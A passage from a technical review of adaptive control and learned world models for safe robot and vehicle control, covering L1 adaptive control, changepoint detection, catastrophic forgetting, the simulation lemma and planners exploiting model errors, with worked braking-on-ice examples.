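All four repairs restrict the adaptation. L1 adaptive control instead lets the estimate change very fast and restricts how much of it reaches the actuators. A predictor simulates the desired dynamics plus an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of how the real system differs from them. The controller corrects $\hat\sigma$ many times a second so that the predictor matches the measured state. It then passes $\hat\sigma$ through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation, and commands the negative of the filtered estimate.

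*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) argues that conventional model-reference controllers lose their robustness guarantees when they adapt fast, but that the filter in L1 control decouples estimation from control, so only the hardware limits how fast the controller can adapt. The paper proves that with fast adaptation the system behaves almost like an ideal controller that is given the true uncertainties but still has to act through the filter.

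Critics object that an L1 controller retains little adaptation. In 2014, Petros Ioannou, Annaswamy and several other specialists argued in a journal note that its filter worsens the guaranteed performance and stability margins compared with the same controller without it. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley argued that the controller converges to an ordinary linear one.

The first-order case shows what they mean. Let the real system follow $\dot y = -a_m y + b(u + \sigma)$, let $u_r$ be the command that would suffice if $\sigma$ were zero, and let the filter be $\omega/(s + \omega)$, where a higher $\omega$ lets faster variation through. If the estimator is so fast that $\hat\sigma$ equals $\sigma$ at every moment, the correction $u_a$ that the controller adds to $u_r$ works out as

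$$u_a = -\frac{\omega}{b}\left[y(t) - y(0) + \int_0^t (a_m y - b u_r)\,dt'\right]$$

One part is proportional to the output and the other to an accumulated mismatch. This is a proportional-integral controller, a fixed design common in industry, and it has no adjustable parameters. If the actuator adds a delay $\tau$, the loop is stable only while $\omega\tau < \pi/2$. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, $\omega$ has to stay below 7.9 per second, however fast the estimator runs. The MIT rule had the same limit on $g$.

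Both sides are therefore partly right, because fast estimation need not destabilise the system but fast correction can. The filter sets the trade-off between fast correction and stability in advance, but does not remove it. A fixed controller that holds an aircraft steady can still be very useful while a model is learning.

Snyder and colleagues combined an L1 controller with NASA's Learn-to-Fly approach, which builds an aerodynamic model during flight, starting from what may be little more than a guess. The L1 controller compensates for the model's errors. They tested the combination on an unmanned fixed-wing aircraft. Their theory doesn't limit the speed of the L1 estimate, but it does limit how often the controller may switch to desired dynamics based on a new model. A Lyapunov function may grow by a factor $\mu$ at each switch and shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ in between, so switches must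 be more than $\ln\mu/\lambda$ seconds apart. For $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 2$ per second, the minimum is 0.69 seconds. The condition guarantees stability but may be stricter than necessary.

In the project's simulations, a controller that rejected disturbances too well also hindered learning, because it suppressed the motion the model needed as data. Dual control addresses this conflict between controlling a system and learning about it.

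### Neural models that update during use

A neural dynamics model that learns while a planner uses it creates the same two loops. Fitting a model instead of adjusting the controller directly does not remove the danger. Rohrs and colleagues found similar results for self-tuning regulators, which choose their actions from a model fitted during operation. Anderson adds that a model identified under one controller may be valid for only a limited range of other controllers, so a new controller based on that model can make the system unstable. A planner that changes its behaviour after every update could quickly leave that range.

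The experiments in the earlier sections hint at these problems, though each result has other possible explanations. The robot arm in the JEPA-TTT study got worse with further training although nothing had changed. That resembles parameter drift, but a network can also lose accuracy on old situations because it trains on new ones. RoboAda reacted to noise when it was restricted to its scale-and-shift hypothesis. The clearest case of a speed limit is the very small step size in the Half-Cheetah tutorial, but the part that adapted was a conventional controller.

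Some of the methods have safeguards that resemble the classical repairs. AdaJEPA and the method of Nagabandi and colleagues reset to the original weights, which limits how far the weights can drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the modified update rules to regularisation, the penalties that keep a network's weights small during training. JEPA-TTT scores higher by not resetting its weights, but it loses the protection that resets provide.

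None of these experiments tests for the classical instability. They mostly compare task scores with and without updating. A direct test would raise the update rate step by step, with an actuator lag and a steady disturbance present throughout, and record when the system starts to oscillate. It would also have to run long enough for slow drift to show. The quadcopter of Cherenson and Panagou stayed safe while its network adapted, but it flew for only five seconds. In the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues, drift took minutes to cause visible instability, and the output looked almost normal until then.

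## Should old data be discarded or kept?

A model that discards old data has to relearn conditions that return. Suppose a mountain road freezes every night and dries out every afternoon. A model with a short memory adapts to the first frost because it soon stops relying on measurements from the dry road, but by the afternoon it has lost what it learned about ice and must relearn it the next night. This can take a few dozen measurements for a single braking parameter and thousands for a neural network. Until the model has relearned how the car brakes on ice, the car plans with the wrong stopping distance.

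Iten and colleagues discard old episodes because a model trained on all the data averages the dynamics of the two roads and fits neither. By contrast, researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, mostly try to preserve old knowledge.

### Detecting a change

A controller that knew when a change had happened could decide case by case. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, build on CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a new condition over the old one:

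$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\right)$$

While the old condition lasts, the logarithm is negative on average and $W_t$ stays near zero. After a change, $W_t$ climbs, and the test raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $h$. Setting $h = |\log\alpha|$ limits the false alarm rate to $\alpha$ per step. The worst-case average delay is then about $|\log\alpha|/D$, where $D$ is the average evidence per measurement after the change.

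Suppose the car brakes at a tenth of full pressure, which gives 0.6 m/s² on dry road and 0.3 m/s² on ice, with a sensor error of 0.3 m/s². Then $D = 0.3^2/(2 \times 0.3^2) = 0.5$. If the designer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 measurements, or one every ten seconds, the test needs about 14 measurements to detect the ice. With one false alarm per million measurements, or about one every three hours, it needs 28, and the car travels 3.3 m in that time. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the delay. The delay depends more on how hard the car brakes. At half pressure, $D$ is 12.5 and one or two measurements are enough, but when the car coasts, $D$ is zero and the test cannot detect the ice.

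CUSUM in this form needs a model of the new condition. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do without one by tracking the run length $r$, the number of measurements since the last change. For every possible $r$, they fit a model to the last $r$ measurements only and compute the probability $p_r(x_t)$ that it gives to the next one. If $H$ is the assumed chance of a change at each step, then

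$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; p_r(x_t)\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\; p_r(x_t)\, H$$

Dividing by the total gives the probability of each run length. With a constant $H$, the probability that $r$ is zero always equals $H$, because no data from the new period exist yet. Evidence of a change appears a few steps later, when short run lengths become more probable than long ones. Predictions average over all run lengths, so old data lose influence only to the extent that new data contradict them. However, the method assumes that the parameters after a change are unrelated to those before it, so if ice formed every night, the method would have to relearn its effects each time.

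### ARCADE

Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, discard only part of the old information after a change. Before deployment, they train a network that turns the state and action into a short list of features $z_k$. In operation the network stays fixed, and the method updates only a matrix $\theta_k$ that corrects a physics model:

$$x_{k+1} = f_{\text{nom}}(x_k, u_k) + \theta_k z_k + \text{noise}$$

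For each row of $\theta_k$, the method keeps an estimate and an information matrix, which it updates by

$$R_k = \gamma_k R_{k-1} + \frac{z_k z_k^\top}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \gamma_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{no change} \\ \beta^2 & \text{change} \end{cases}$$

This is recursive least squares with a forgetting factor that switches on only after a change. To decide whether one has occurred, the method compares how well the two versions predict the new measurement. With a prior probability of change $\pi$ (0.05 in the experiments),

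$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{\pi\, p_1}{\pi\, p_1 + (1-\pi)\, p_0}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the measurement with and without a change. Because one measurement rarely settles the matter, the method follows several possible histories of changes at once. Every history splits in two at each step, and the method keeps the 5 or 15 most probable ones and averages their predictions.

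Its theorem concerns prediction error. Over $T$ steps with at most $\kappa$ changes and $\ell$ features, the total squared error exceeds that of the best matrices chosen in hindsight, one for each period between changes, by at most the order of

$$\log T + \kappa\,\ell\,\log T$$

If the number of changes is fixed, the bound guarantees that the average excess per step tends to zero as $T$ grows. If a change comes every 100 steps, $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $T$ and this guarantee no longer holds. The proof also treats each period as a fresh learning problem and assumes that the method has kept the true history of changes. Like the regret bound of Iten and colleagues, this bound allows a large error just after a change.

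The first test used a simulated cart that balances a pole. At steps 0, 40 and 80 of a 120-step run, Yadav and colleagues pushed the cart sideways with a force of 2 N or cut the masses by 10%. The cumulative prediction error was 5.83 with change detection, 10.28 without it and 24.03 with no updating.

They then flew a real quadrotor of about 0.55 kg in a figure of eight under MPC. A payload of 75, 125 or 175 g hung from a cable, and an electromagnet released it just before the second lap. With the heaviest payload at 2.5 m/s, the typical tracking error was 26.9 cm for the physics model alone, 17.8 cm for the best rival method, 13.5 cm for ARCADE without change detection and 12.0 cm for the full method. With the lightest payload at 0.5 m/s, the error was 8.6 cm for the physics model, 6.5 cm for ARCADE without detection and 5.4 cm for the full method. Across the nine combinations of payload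 and speed, ARCADE without detection achieved between 66% and 90% of the full method's improvement over the physics model. Detection should matter most just after the drop, and the full method was the quickest to return to within 5 cm of the correct height.

ARCADE without detection never forgets anything, so the tests show that some forgetting helps. They leave out an obvious alternative, a constant forgetting factor, which might have done as well. The published settings make this more likely. On the quadrotor, $\beta$ was 0.997, so one detected change discards only 0.6% of the old information. By the paper's formula, the prediction of a single quantity would have to be off by at least 31 standard deviations before a change became more likely than not. On the cart, where $\beta$ was 0.9, the figures are 19% and 5.7 standard deviations. It is therefore unclear how the quadrotor's model reset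 when the payload fell.

Each update took less than 8 milliseconds, so computing time did not limit the response. The flights measured tracking error, not collisions. When the model is uncertain, the planner penalises departures from the planned path more heavily but does not stay farther from obstacles.

### When old data still help

World models usually learn from a large store of past experience. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) trained one on a simulated walking robot for 150,000 frames, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. One version kept all its data, another kept only the newest 10,000 transitions, and a third kept all its data but reset the part of the network that predicts motion.

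In the first 30,000 frames after gravity doubled, the average score was 268 with all data kept, 323 with old data dropped and 171 with the restarted model. Over the next 60,000 frames, the scores were 256, 459 and 441, respectively. Weaker motors produced a similar pattern. In the version that kept everything, five sixths of the data still came from before the change 30,000 frames after it happened. When gravity rose by only half, much of what the model had learned was still correct, and the version that kept everything recovered to about 900, roughly its old level, while the version that dropped old data scored about 716.

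In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the change. A CUSUM test on the model's prediction error took 200 to 1,000 frames to detect the doubled gravity. Recovery took tens of thousands of frames, most of them spent relearning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that trains only on new data can lose old abilities almost completely, because it uses the same weights for old and new tasks. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) measured it in a robot model that predicts camera images and the actions behind a movement. After ordinary training on one further task, the model retained 8% of its earlier success at inferring actions. When training also included examples the model had generated itself, it retained more than 75%.

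Keeping the model accurate may not be enough to preserve the behaviour. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained agents on a series of small grid puzzles and stored all their experience. After four puzzles, the score on the second had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6, in all three runs. The world model still identified that puzzle's rewards as well as before, and the decline was in the policy. An MPC controller computes each action from the model instead of using a separate policy, so stored data may protect it better.

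Old data helped Nijjer's world model but hindered Yang's because only Nijjer's input identified the current environment. A picture of the grid shows which puzzle the agent is in, so one network can learn all the puzzles without contradiction. In Yang's case, doubling gravity changes the result of taking the same action in the same state, so a network can fit both gravity settings only if another input, such as recent history, shows which one applies.

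### Elastic weight consolidation

Storing all past data takes memory. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, protects the weights instead. After training on task A, it saves a copy $\bar w$ of the weights and estimates how much each one matters. Training on the next task then minimises

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(w_j - \bar w_j)^2$$

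$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the protection. The importance $F_j$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's outputs on task A. If a small change in a weight would strongly alter those outputs, changing that weight incurs a large penalty. The other weights can still change to fit the new task.

This works if the network can store the new task in weights that the old one hardly uses. But in the braking model, both roads depend on the same parameter. If the new data and the penalty count equally, the estimate settles halfway between 6 and 3 m/s². A car that plans with 4.5 m/s² starts braking 16 m from the wall and, on ice, hits the wall at 6.9 m/s.

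### Plasticity loss

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things after long training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) names three mechanisms of this plasticity loss: neurons that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become copies of one another. It also cites a 2024 study by Dohare and colleagues, in which standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million training steps. Remedies include replacing neurons that contribute almost nothing and using the partial resets of Iten and colleagues.

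Loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, may be less of a danger when the environment changes gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found that networks kept this ability much longer when each task blended slowly into the next. Its tasks involved labelling images and transforming text, so the result may not carry over to a controller whose own actions determine its data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that plasticity loss in simulated control tasks with noise was greatest early in training. In the hardest of the noisy settings, however, unstable learning of the value estimates caused more failures than plasticity loss did.

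### Staying safe and remembering at once

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can both remember old conditions and obey a safety constraint. In two of their benchmarks, a simulated robot, either a two-legged "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant", must run fast but stay below a speed limit. Every million steps, the robot loses its front or back legs or gets them back, and each condition returns later. In the third benchmark, a robot arm must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the series, without tipping a coffee mug in its way.

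The baseline is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Three methods (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID) add a limit on safety costs, and two add memory (EWC or replay of stored experience). Coursey and colleagues also propose two methods that combine safety and memory. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but protects weights less if they led to unsafe actions. In the tables, forgetting is the drop in reward when the agent returns to a condition, as a fraction of its earlier improvement from training there. All figures are averages over five runs.

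| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
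| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

For the arm, the first column is the share of tasks completed, and forgetting refers to that share.

| Method | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
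| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to maintain safety and prevent forgetting at the same time. The strongest support comes from their experiments with the arm. Every method that completed most tasks had high safety costs and lost at least a third of its success when a task returned. The methods that forgot little had low success to begin with. CPO's safety costs jumped both times the button task replaced the faucet task, although the mug and the rule about it had not changed. Safe EWC avoided the jump but completed only 14% of tasks. Safety costs varied so much between runs and tasks that small differences between methods mean little.

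The conflict is milder on the cheetah and the ant. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both. On the cheetah, it also forgot less than every method except replay, but it earned 22% less reward than PPO. A robot that has forgotten how to run is too slow to break a speed limit, so these two benchmarks provide little evidence about accidents caused by forgetting.

The study makes the problem easier in two ways. It gives the agents the time of each change in conditions, which EWC needs to save the weights at the right moment. It also uses soft constraints, which limit the average cost but permit individual violations. One jump like CPO's could crash a car that is near a wall.

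All these agents learn policies, in which the safety rule and the skill share the same weights, so training on a new task can damage both. A planner that uses a learned dynamics model stores its safety constraint separately. New training can make its predictions of how a car brakes on ice less accurate, but it doesn't remove the requirement to stop before a wall. The results may therefore overstate the danger for planners.

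### One model per condition

A controller with a library of models doesn't have to choose between losing old knowledge and mixing it with new. It stores one model for each condition, freezes or sets aside those that do not apply, and brings them back when they do. *Multiple Model-based Reinforcement Learning* used a fixed set of models in 2002, and a 2006 method added new ones as needed, according to *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024). Alegre and colleagues use their change detector to decide when to switch to a stored model and policy and when to create new ones.

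Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, choose among neural dynamics models without being told when conditions change. The probability of condition $i$ after a measurement is proportional to

$$n_i \, p_i(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the measurement, and $n_i$ is the number of earlier measurements assigned to it. A new model competes on the same terms, with a constant in place of $n_i$. Each model then takes a gradient step in proportion to its probability, so a model that does not apply hardly changes. New models start from meta-trained weights. In simulations with slopes and motor failures, the method recognised earlier conditions and outperformed both a single continually updated model and the authors' previous method, which returns to its original weights at every step.

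The factor $n_i$ favours common conditions, which is a drawback for safety. Suppose the car has recorded 900 measurements on dry road and 100 on ice. A new measurement must be more than nine times as probable under the ice model as under the dry-road model to make ice the more likely condition. At a tenth of full brake pressure, a typical icy measurement is only 1.6 times as probable, so the car keeps planning for a dry road. A safety filter can use the same library more cautiously by planning for the weakest braking predicted by any stored model that the data have not ruled out.

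The best evidence that model libraries prevent accidents is still the quadrotor experiment of AL-Sunni and colleagues, in which a controller using a library of candidate models avoided every collision. The designers built that library in advance, so the experiment does not show how well a controller can build its own. Learned libraries also grow with every new condition. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative called HyperCRL, in which a single fixed-size network generates the weights of each condition's model.

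### Matching the memory to the change

Continuous forgetting suits steady trends such as wear or fuel burn, because the old condition never returns and there is no sudden change to detect. Yang's detector is designed to adjust to slow drift. If a change is severe and permanent, such as a broken motor, it is better to detect it and discard the old data at once. After a mild change, keeping old data can help more than it hurts, as it did when gravity increased by 50%. A library suits conditions that come and go, such as ice or a payload.

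A controller can often set old data aside without deleting them, in case the change was temporary or the alarm was false. But storage is limited, and in Coursey and colleagues' experiments, replay on the ant and the arm exhausted the computer's 256 GB of memory.

Real systems combine these kinds of change, so a stored model can become out of date. Suppose last winter's ice model predicts 3 m/s² of braking, but the tyres have worn since and now provide only 2.7 m/s². A car that recalls the model instantly and brakes 24 m from the wall still hits it at 3.8 m/s. The recalled model is much better than the dry-road one, but its error bound has to allow for whatever may have changed since the controller last used it.

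## Does a more accurate model make control safer?

The bottleneck claim depends on the assumption that a controller with better predictions violates fewer constraints. This is plausible for a planner with a perfect model, which makes no prediction errors. The link is weaker when a model improves but remains imperfect. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a system is safe.

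### The simulation lemma

Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the predicted result of a plan. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits how large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for plans of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the model's largest error in the reward for one step, and $p$ the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. For every policy $\pi$, the real return $J(\pi)$ and the predicted return $\hat J(\pi)$ then satisfy

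$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \varepsilon_R H + p\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of $H$ because one mistake can make every later reward wrong. With probability at most $p$, the model and the real system diverge at the first step, and the remaining $H-1$ rewards may all be wrong. If they diverge at the second step, $H-2$ rewards may be wrong, and so on. Adding up $p(H-1) + p(H-2) + \dots + p$ gives the second term. If $p$ is 1% and the rewards are exact, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for ten steps, but 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a hundred steps.

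For long plans this overstates the error, because the model and the system can diverge for the first time only once. Lobel and Parr correct the count and get a bound of 36.6 instead of 49.5 for a hundred steps. They also construct a pair of systems whose error exactly equals their bound, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing what the model learns to predict.

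By the same reasoning, a policy's predicted and real probabilities of colliding within $H$ steps differ by at most $1-(1-p)^H$. For $p = 1\%$, the bound is 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred.

The lemma gives no useful bound for the car on ice, because the model predicts a slightly wrong speed at every step, which makes $p$ equal to 1. The error in metres still grows in the same way. At 100 steps per second, the dry-road model's speed prediction is off by only 0.03 m/s after one step of braking. Its position error after $t$ seconds is ½ × 3 × t², or 1.5 m after one second and 6 m after the two seconds in which the planner expects to stop.

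One response is to plan less far ahead. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time because of the quadratic growth. This doesn't work for a car near a wall on ice. Stopping takes four seconds, or 400 steps, so a planner that looks only ten steps ahead would not predict the collision until it was unavoidable.

### How planners exploit a model's errors

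The lemma covers a policy chosen without regard to the model's errors, but a planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, which favours plans whose results the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes that all pass an obstacle at the same real distance, and each predicted distance has an independent random error of 0.5 m. The route with the largest predicted distance will on average pass 1.6 m closer to the obstacle than predicted. With 32 routes, the difference is 1.0 m, so a more thorough search tends to select a plan with a larger error. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting plan can fall short of the best one by up to twice the lemma's bound, because the model may underestimate the best plan's result and overestimate the chosen plan's.

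Researchers call this model exploitation. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define it as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. A model is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

They prove that if a planner can vary its policy continuously, such a pair always exists, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings is a complete tie. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It includes disagreements of any size, so it does not show that exploitation is usually dangerous.

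A second theorem is more useful to a designer who tolerates small disagreements. If the tolerance equals the maximum reward for one step, planning is safe in this sense up to an effective horizon of $1 + 1/\sqrt p$ steps. The horizon is 11 steps for $p = 1\%$ and 101 steps for $p = 0.01\%$, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

Experiments show that current planners run into this problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner which adjusts its actions to improve the predicted outcome often ends up with sequences unlike any in the training data, where the model's errors are large. Its remedy is to correct the paths that the planner proposes and retrain the model on them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often a planner's final plan failed on problems that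 the planner had solved at some point during its search. The failure rates in three comparisons were 52%, 16% and 7%. Limiting the actions to a set range lowered the first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%.

Updating the model during use corrects only some of these errors. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (2026) points out that the planner's choices determine which data the next update receives. If the model wrongly predicts that a good route is blocked, the planner avoids it and the error remains. The paper proposes a bias towards models that promise higher returns, so the robot tries such routes. This resembles dual control and suits robots that can fail without serious harm. In a car, the same bias would favour a model that predicts strong braking, which is dangerous if the brakes are weak.

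### Objective mismatch

A model can be more accurate on average and still less safe. In the friction simulation of Zhou and colleagues, the controller with a fixed coefficient of 0.6 crashed and the one with 0.3 did not. Yet 0.6 was the more accurate value on average over the 2,411 m track, with an error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.25 for 0.3. The crash happened on the icy stretch, where 0.3 was exactly right and 0.6 was twice the real value. On stretches with more grip, 0.3 was much too low, but this only made the driving slower.

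Their adaptive controller takes this difference into account. When the tyres start to slide, the data no longer fit its tyre model, so it stops learning and deliberately errs on the safe side by moving the estimate step by step towards the lowest permitted grip. There is also less room for error near the limit of grip. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a conventional steering controller had to know the friction to within about 2% when it used all the available grip.

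In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) described a general problem: training a model to maximize the likelihood of its one-step predictions may not help the planner collect more reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of the Half-Cheetah runner. On data from the whole range of states, a model's accuracy showed no clear relation to the reward its controller earned. The relation was stronger on data from expert runs, which cover the states that matter for the task.

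They also deliberately changed the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters. This cut the controller's reward from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data slightly improved. The planned actions barely changed except at one moment. In another test, they gave more weight to training data closer to the best path, which helped when data were scarce. But this requires knowing the best path beforehand, and a model trained too narrowly failed when the controller strayed from that path.

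*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) distinguishes the size of a model's errors from which variables they affect. A simulated agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Only six of the twelve state variables matter for this task. Two models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded in 97% of runs with the first model, whose errors were in the irrelevant variables, and in 37% with the second, whose errors were in the relevant ones.

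A variable can become relevant when the task changes. In a second task, an object's colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. One model's errors in the colour had been harmless before, but now its success rate fell to 82%, and in some runs the agent walked into the hazard. Another model had slightly larger total error, but in a variable that still did not matter, and its success rate stayed at 97%.

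Rare events are harder to handle. One of their learned models trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it wrongly predicted what happens at the pickup, and the agent never reached the goal. Measuring error only on the relevant variables did not solve this, because the learned model with the lowest such error succeeded in just 4% of runs. The grid is far simpler than a road, but records of ordinary driving contain few emergency stops, so a model trained on them could make similar errors.

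Results for world models that use images are similar but less clear. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), planning with the two most accurate of three models did worse than random actions when the goal was far away. The models also differed in how much history they received, which may be the cause. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) changed how strongly a model's predictions respond. In one case, a moderate reduction increased the error five steps ahead but improved control. The most extreme reduction increased the error and made control worse in all nine settings. Very poor predictions therefore make control worse, but among decent models, average error is a weak guide to how well control will work.

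Objective mismatch may matter more when the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that in a single fixed task, a model can be adequate even if it is accurate only along the agent's usual path. A change can force the agent off that path, into states where the model was never accurate.

### Accuracy before the last safe moment

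For the car approaching the wall, the relevant quantity is the deceleration at full braking. A perfect model of the engine and steering would not help it stop. The deceleration estimate also has to be ready before the car is 24 m from the wall. By 13 m, even the exact value is useless, because the car brakes fully from there regardless of the estimate.

A light test brake 40 m from the wall detects the ice in time. As before, the car brakes at a tenth of full pressure and takes 100 measurements per second, each estimating full-braking deceleration with a standard error of 3 m/s². To be cautious, the planner then uses a deceleration two standard errors below the estimate. The table shows how far from the wall the test has to begin if the estimate equals the true value of 3 m/s².

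| Measurements | Standard error (m/s²) | Distance covered during the test | Planned stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.9 m | 47.6 m | 49.5 m |
| 36 | 0.50 | 4.3 m | 35.4 m | 39.7 m |
| 50 | 0.42 | 6.0 m | 32.6 m | 38.6 m |
| 100 | 0.30 | 11.9 m | 28.5 m | 40.4 m |
| 400 | 0.15 | 45.6 m | 21.6 m | 67.2 m |

Starting 40 m from the wall, tests of 36 or 50 measurements leave enough room. The test of 400 measurements would produce the most accurate model, but the car would reach the wall before completing it. Braking harder during the test would give the same accuracy sooner but cause more disruption on a dry road. The test works only if the surface at 40 m is the same as the surface nearer the wall.

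A rough estimate at 36 m is therefore more useful than an exact one at 13 m. But a benchmark that averages prediction error over a whole run would rank the exact estimate higher if that estimate lasted long enough.

### Outdated, updated and true models under one planner

Few newer studies run the full comparison needed to test the bottleneck claim. *Adaptive-MHE* (Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv, 2026) comes close. In it, a simulated four-legged robot pushes a box across a floor whose friction coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.8. As the robot pushes, its controller runs simulations with many candidate values of mass and friction, and adopts those that best reproduce the recent motion. The robot reached the goal in 2 of 15 runs with fixed parameters, 13 with updated ones and all 15 with the true ones, so the outdated model was the main limit on success.

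The benefit of updating the model depends on the measure. On the same kind of floor, the typical error in the robot's forward speed was 0.099 m/s with the fixed model, 0.097 with the updated one and 0.095 with the true one. Updating barely reduced this error, even though it made the friction estimate much more accurate. Neither measure counts accidents, since a failed run here means the box stopped short of its target.

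Two other studies record safety failures, but neither includes a run with the true model. In *LLA-MPC on Embedded Hardware* (2026), a robot car drove on a mix of surfaces with an abrupt change in height. The car crashed after one lap with a fixed model, but drove more than six laps with an adaptive controller that compares thousands of models in parallel. The adaptive model's predictions were also more accurate on average.

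The other study, *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), adapts a model of a person. Its controller shares the steering of a legged robot with a simulated human operator, whose actions it has to predict. Without adaptation, the median prediction error was 0.262, and the robot came too close to obstacles in 8 of 10 trials. At three increasing speeds of adaptation, the errors were 0.117, 0.089 and 0.093, and the robot came too close in 0, 2 and 0 trials. The large improvement in accuracy over no adaptation made the robot much safer. Among the adapted versions, only the most accurate came too close to obstacles, but two trials in ten could be chance.

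The quadrotor experiment of AL-Sunni and colleagues is the clearest test because it counted collisions under all three kinds of model. It supports the claim that model adaptation is the bottleneck for safe control when used with the experiment's fixed filter. Together, these studies suggest that replacing a badly wrong model improves safety a great deal, but they provide little evidence about whether further accuracy helps once the model is roughly right.

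### A safety constraint from a fixed model

If a new model may be wrong in places that the planner will find, a second model can check its plans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, combined the two in an early system called CASRL. A prior model $h$ comes from simulation without disturbances and stays fixed during adaptation. A learned model $g$ estimates how the current environment differs, using the transitions $C$ observed so far in the episode. The controller predicts each plan twice:

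$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t, C), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = h(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

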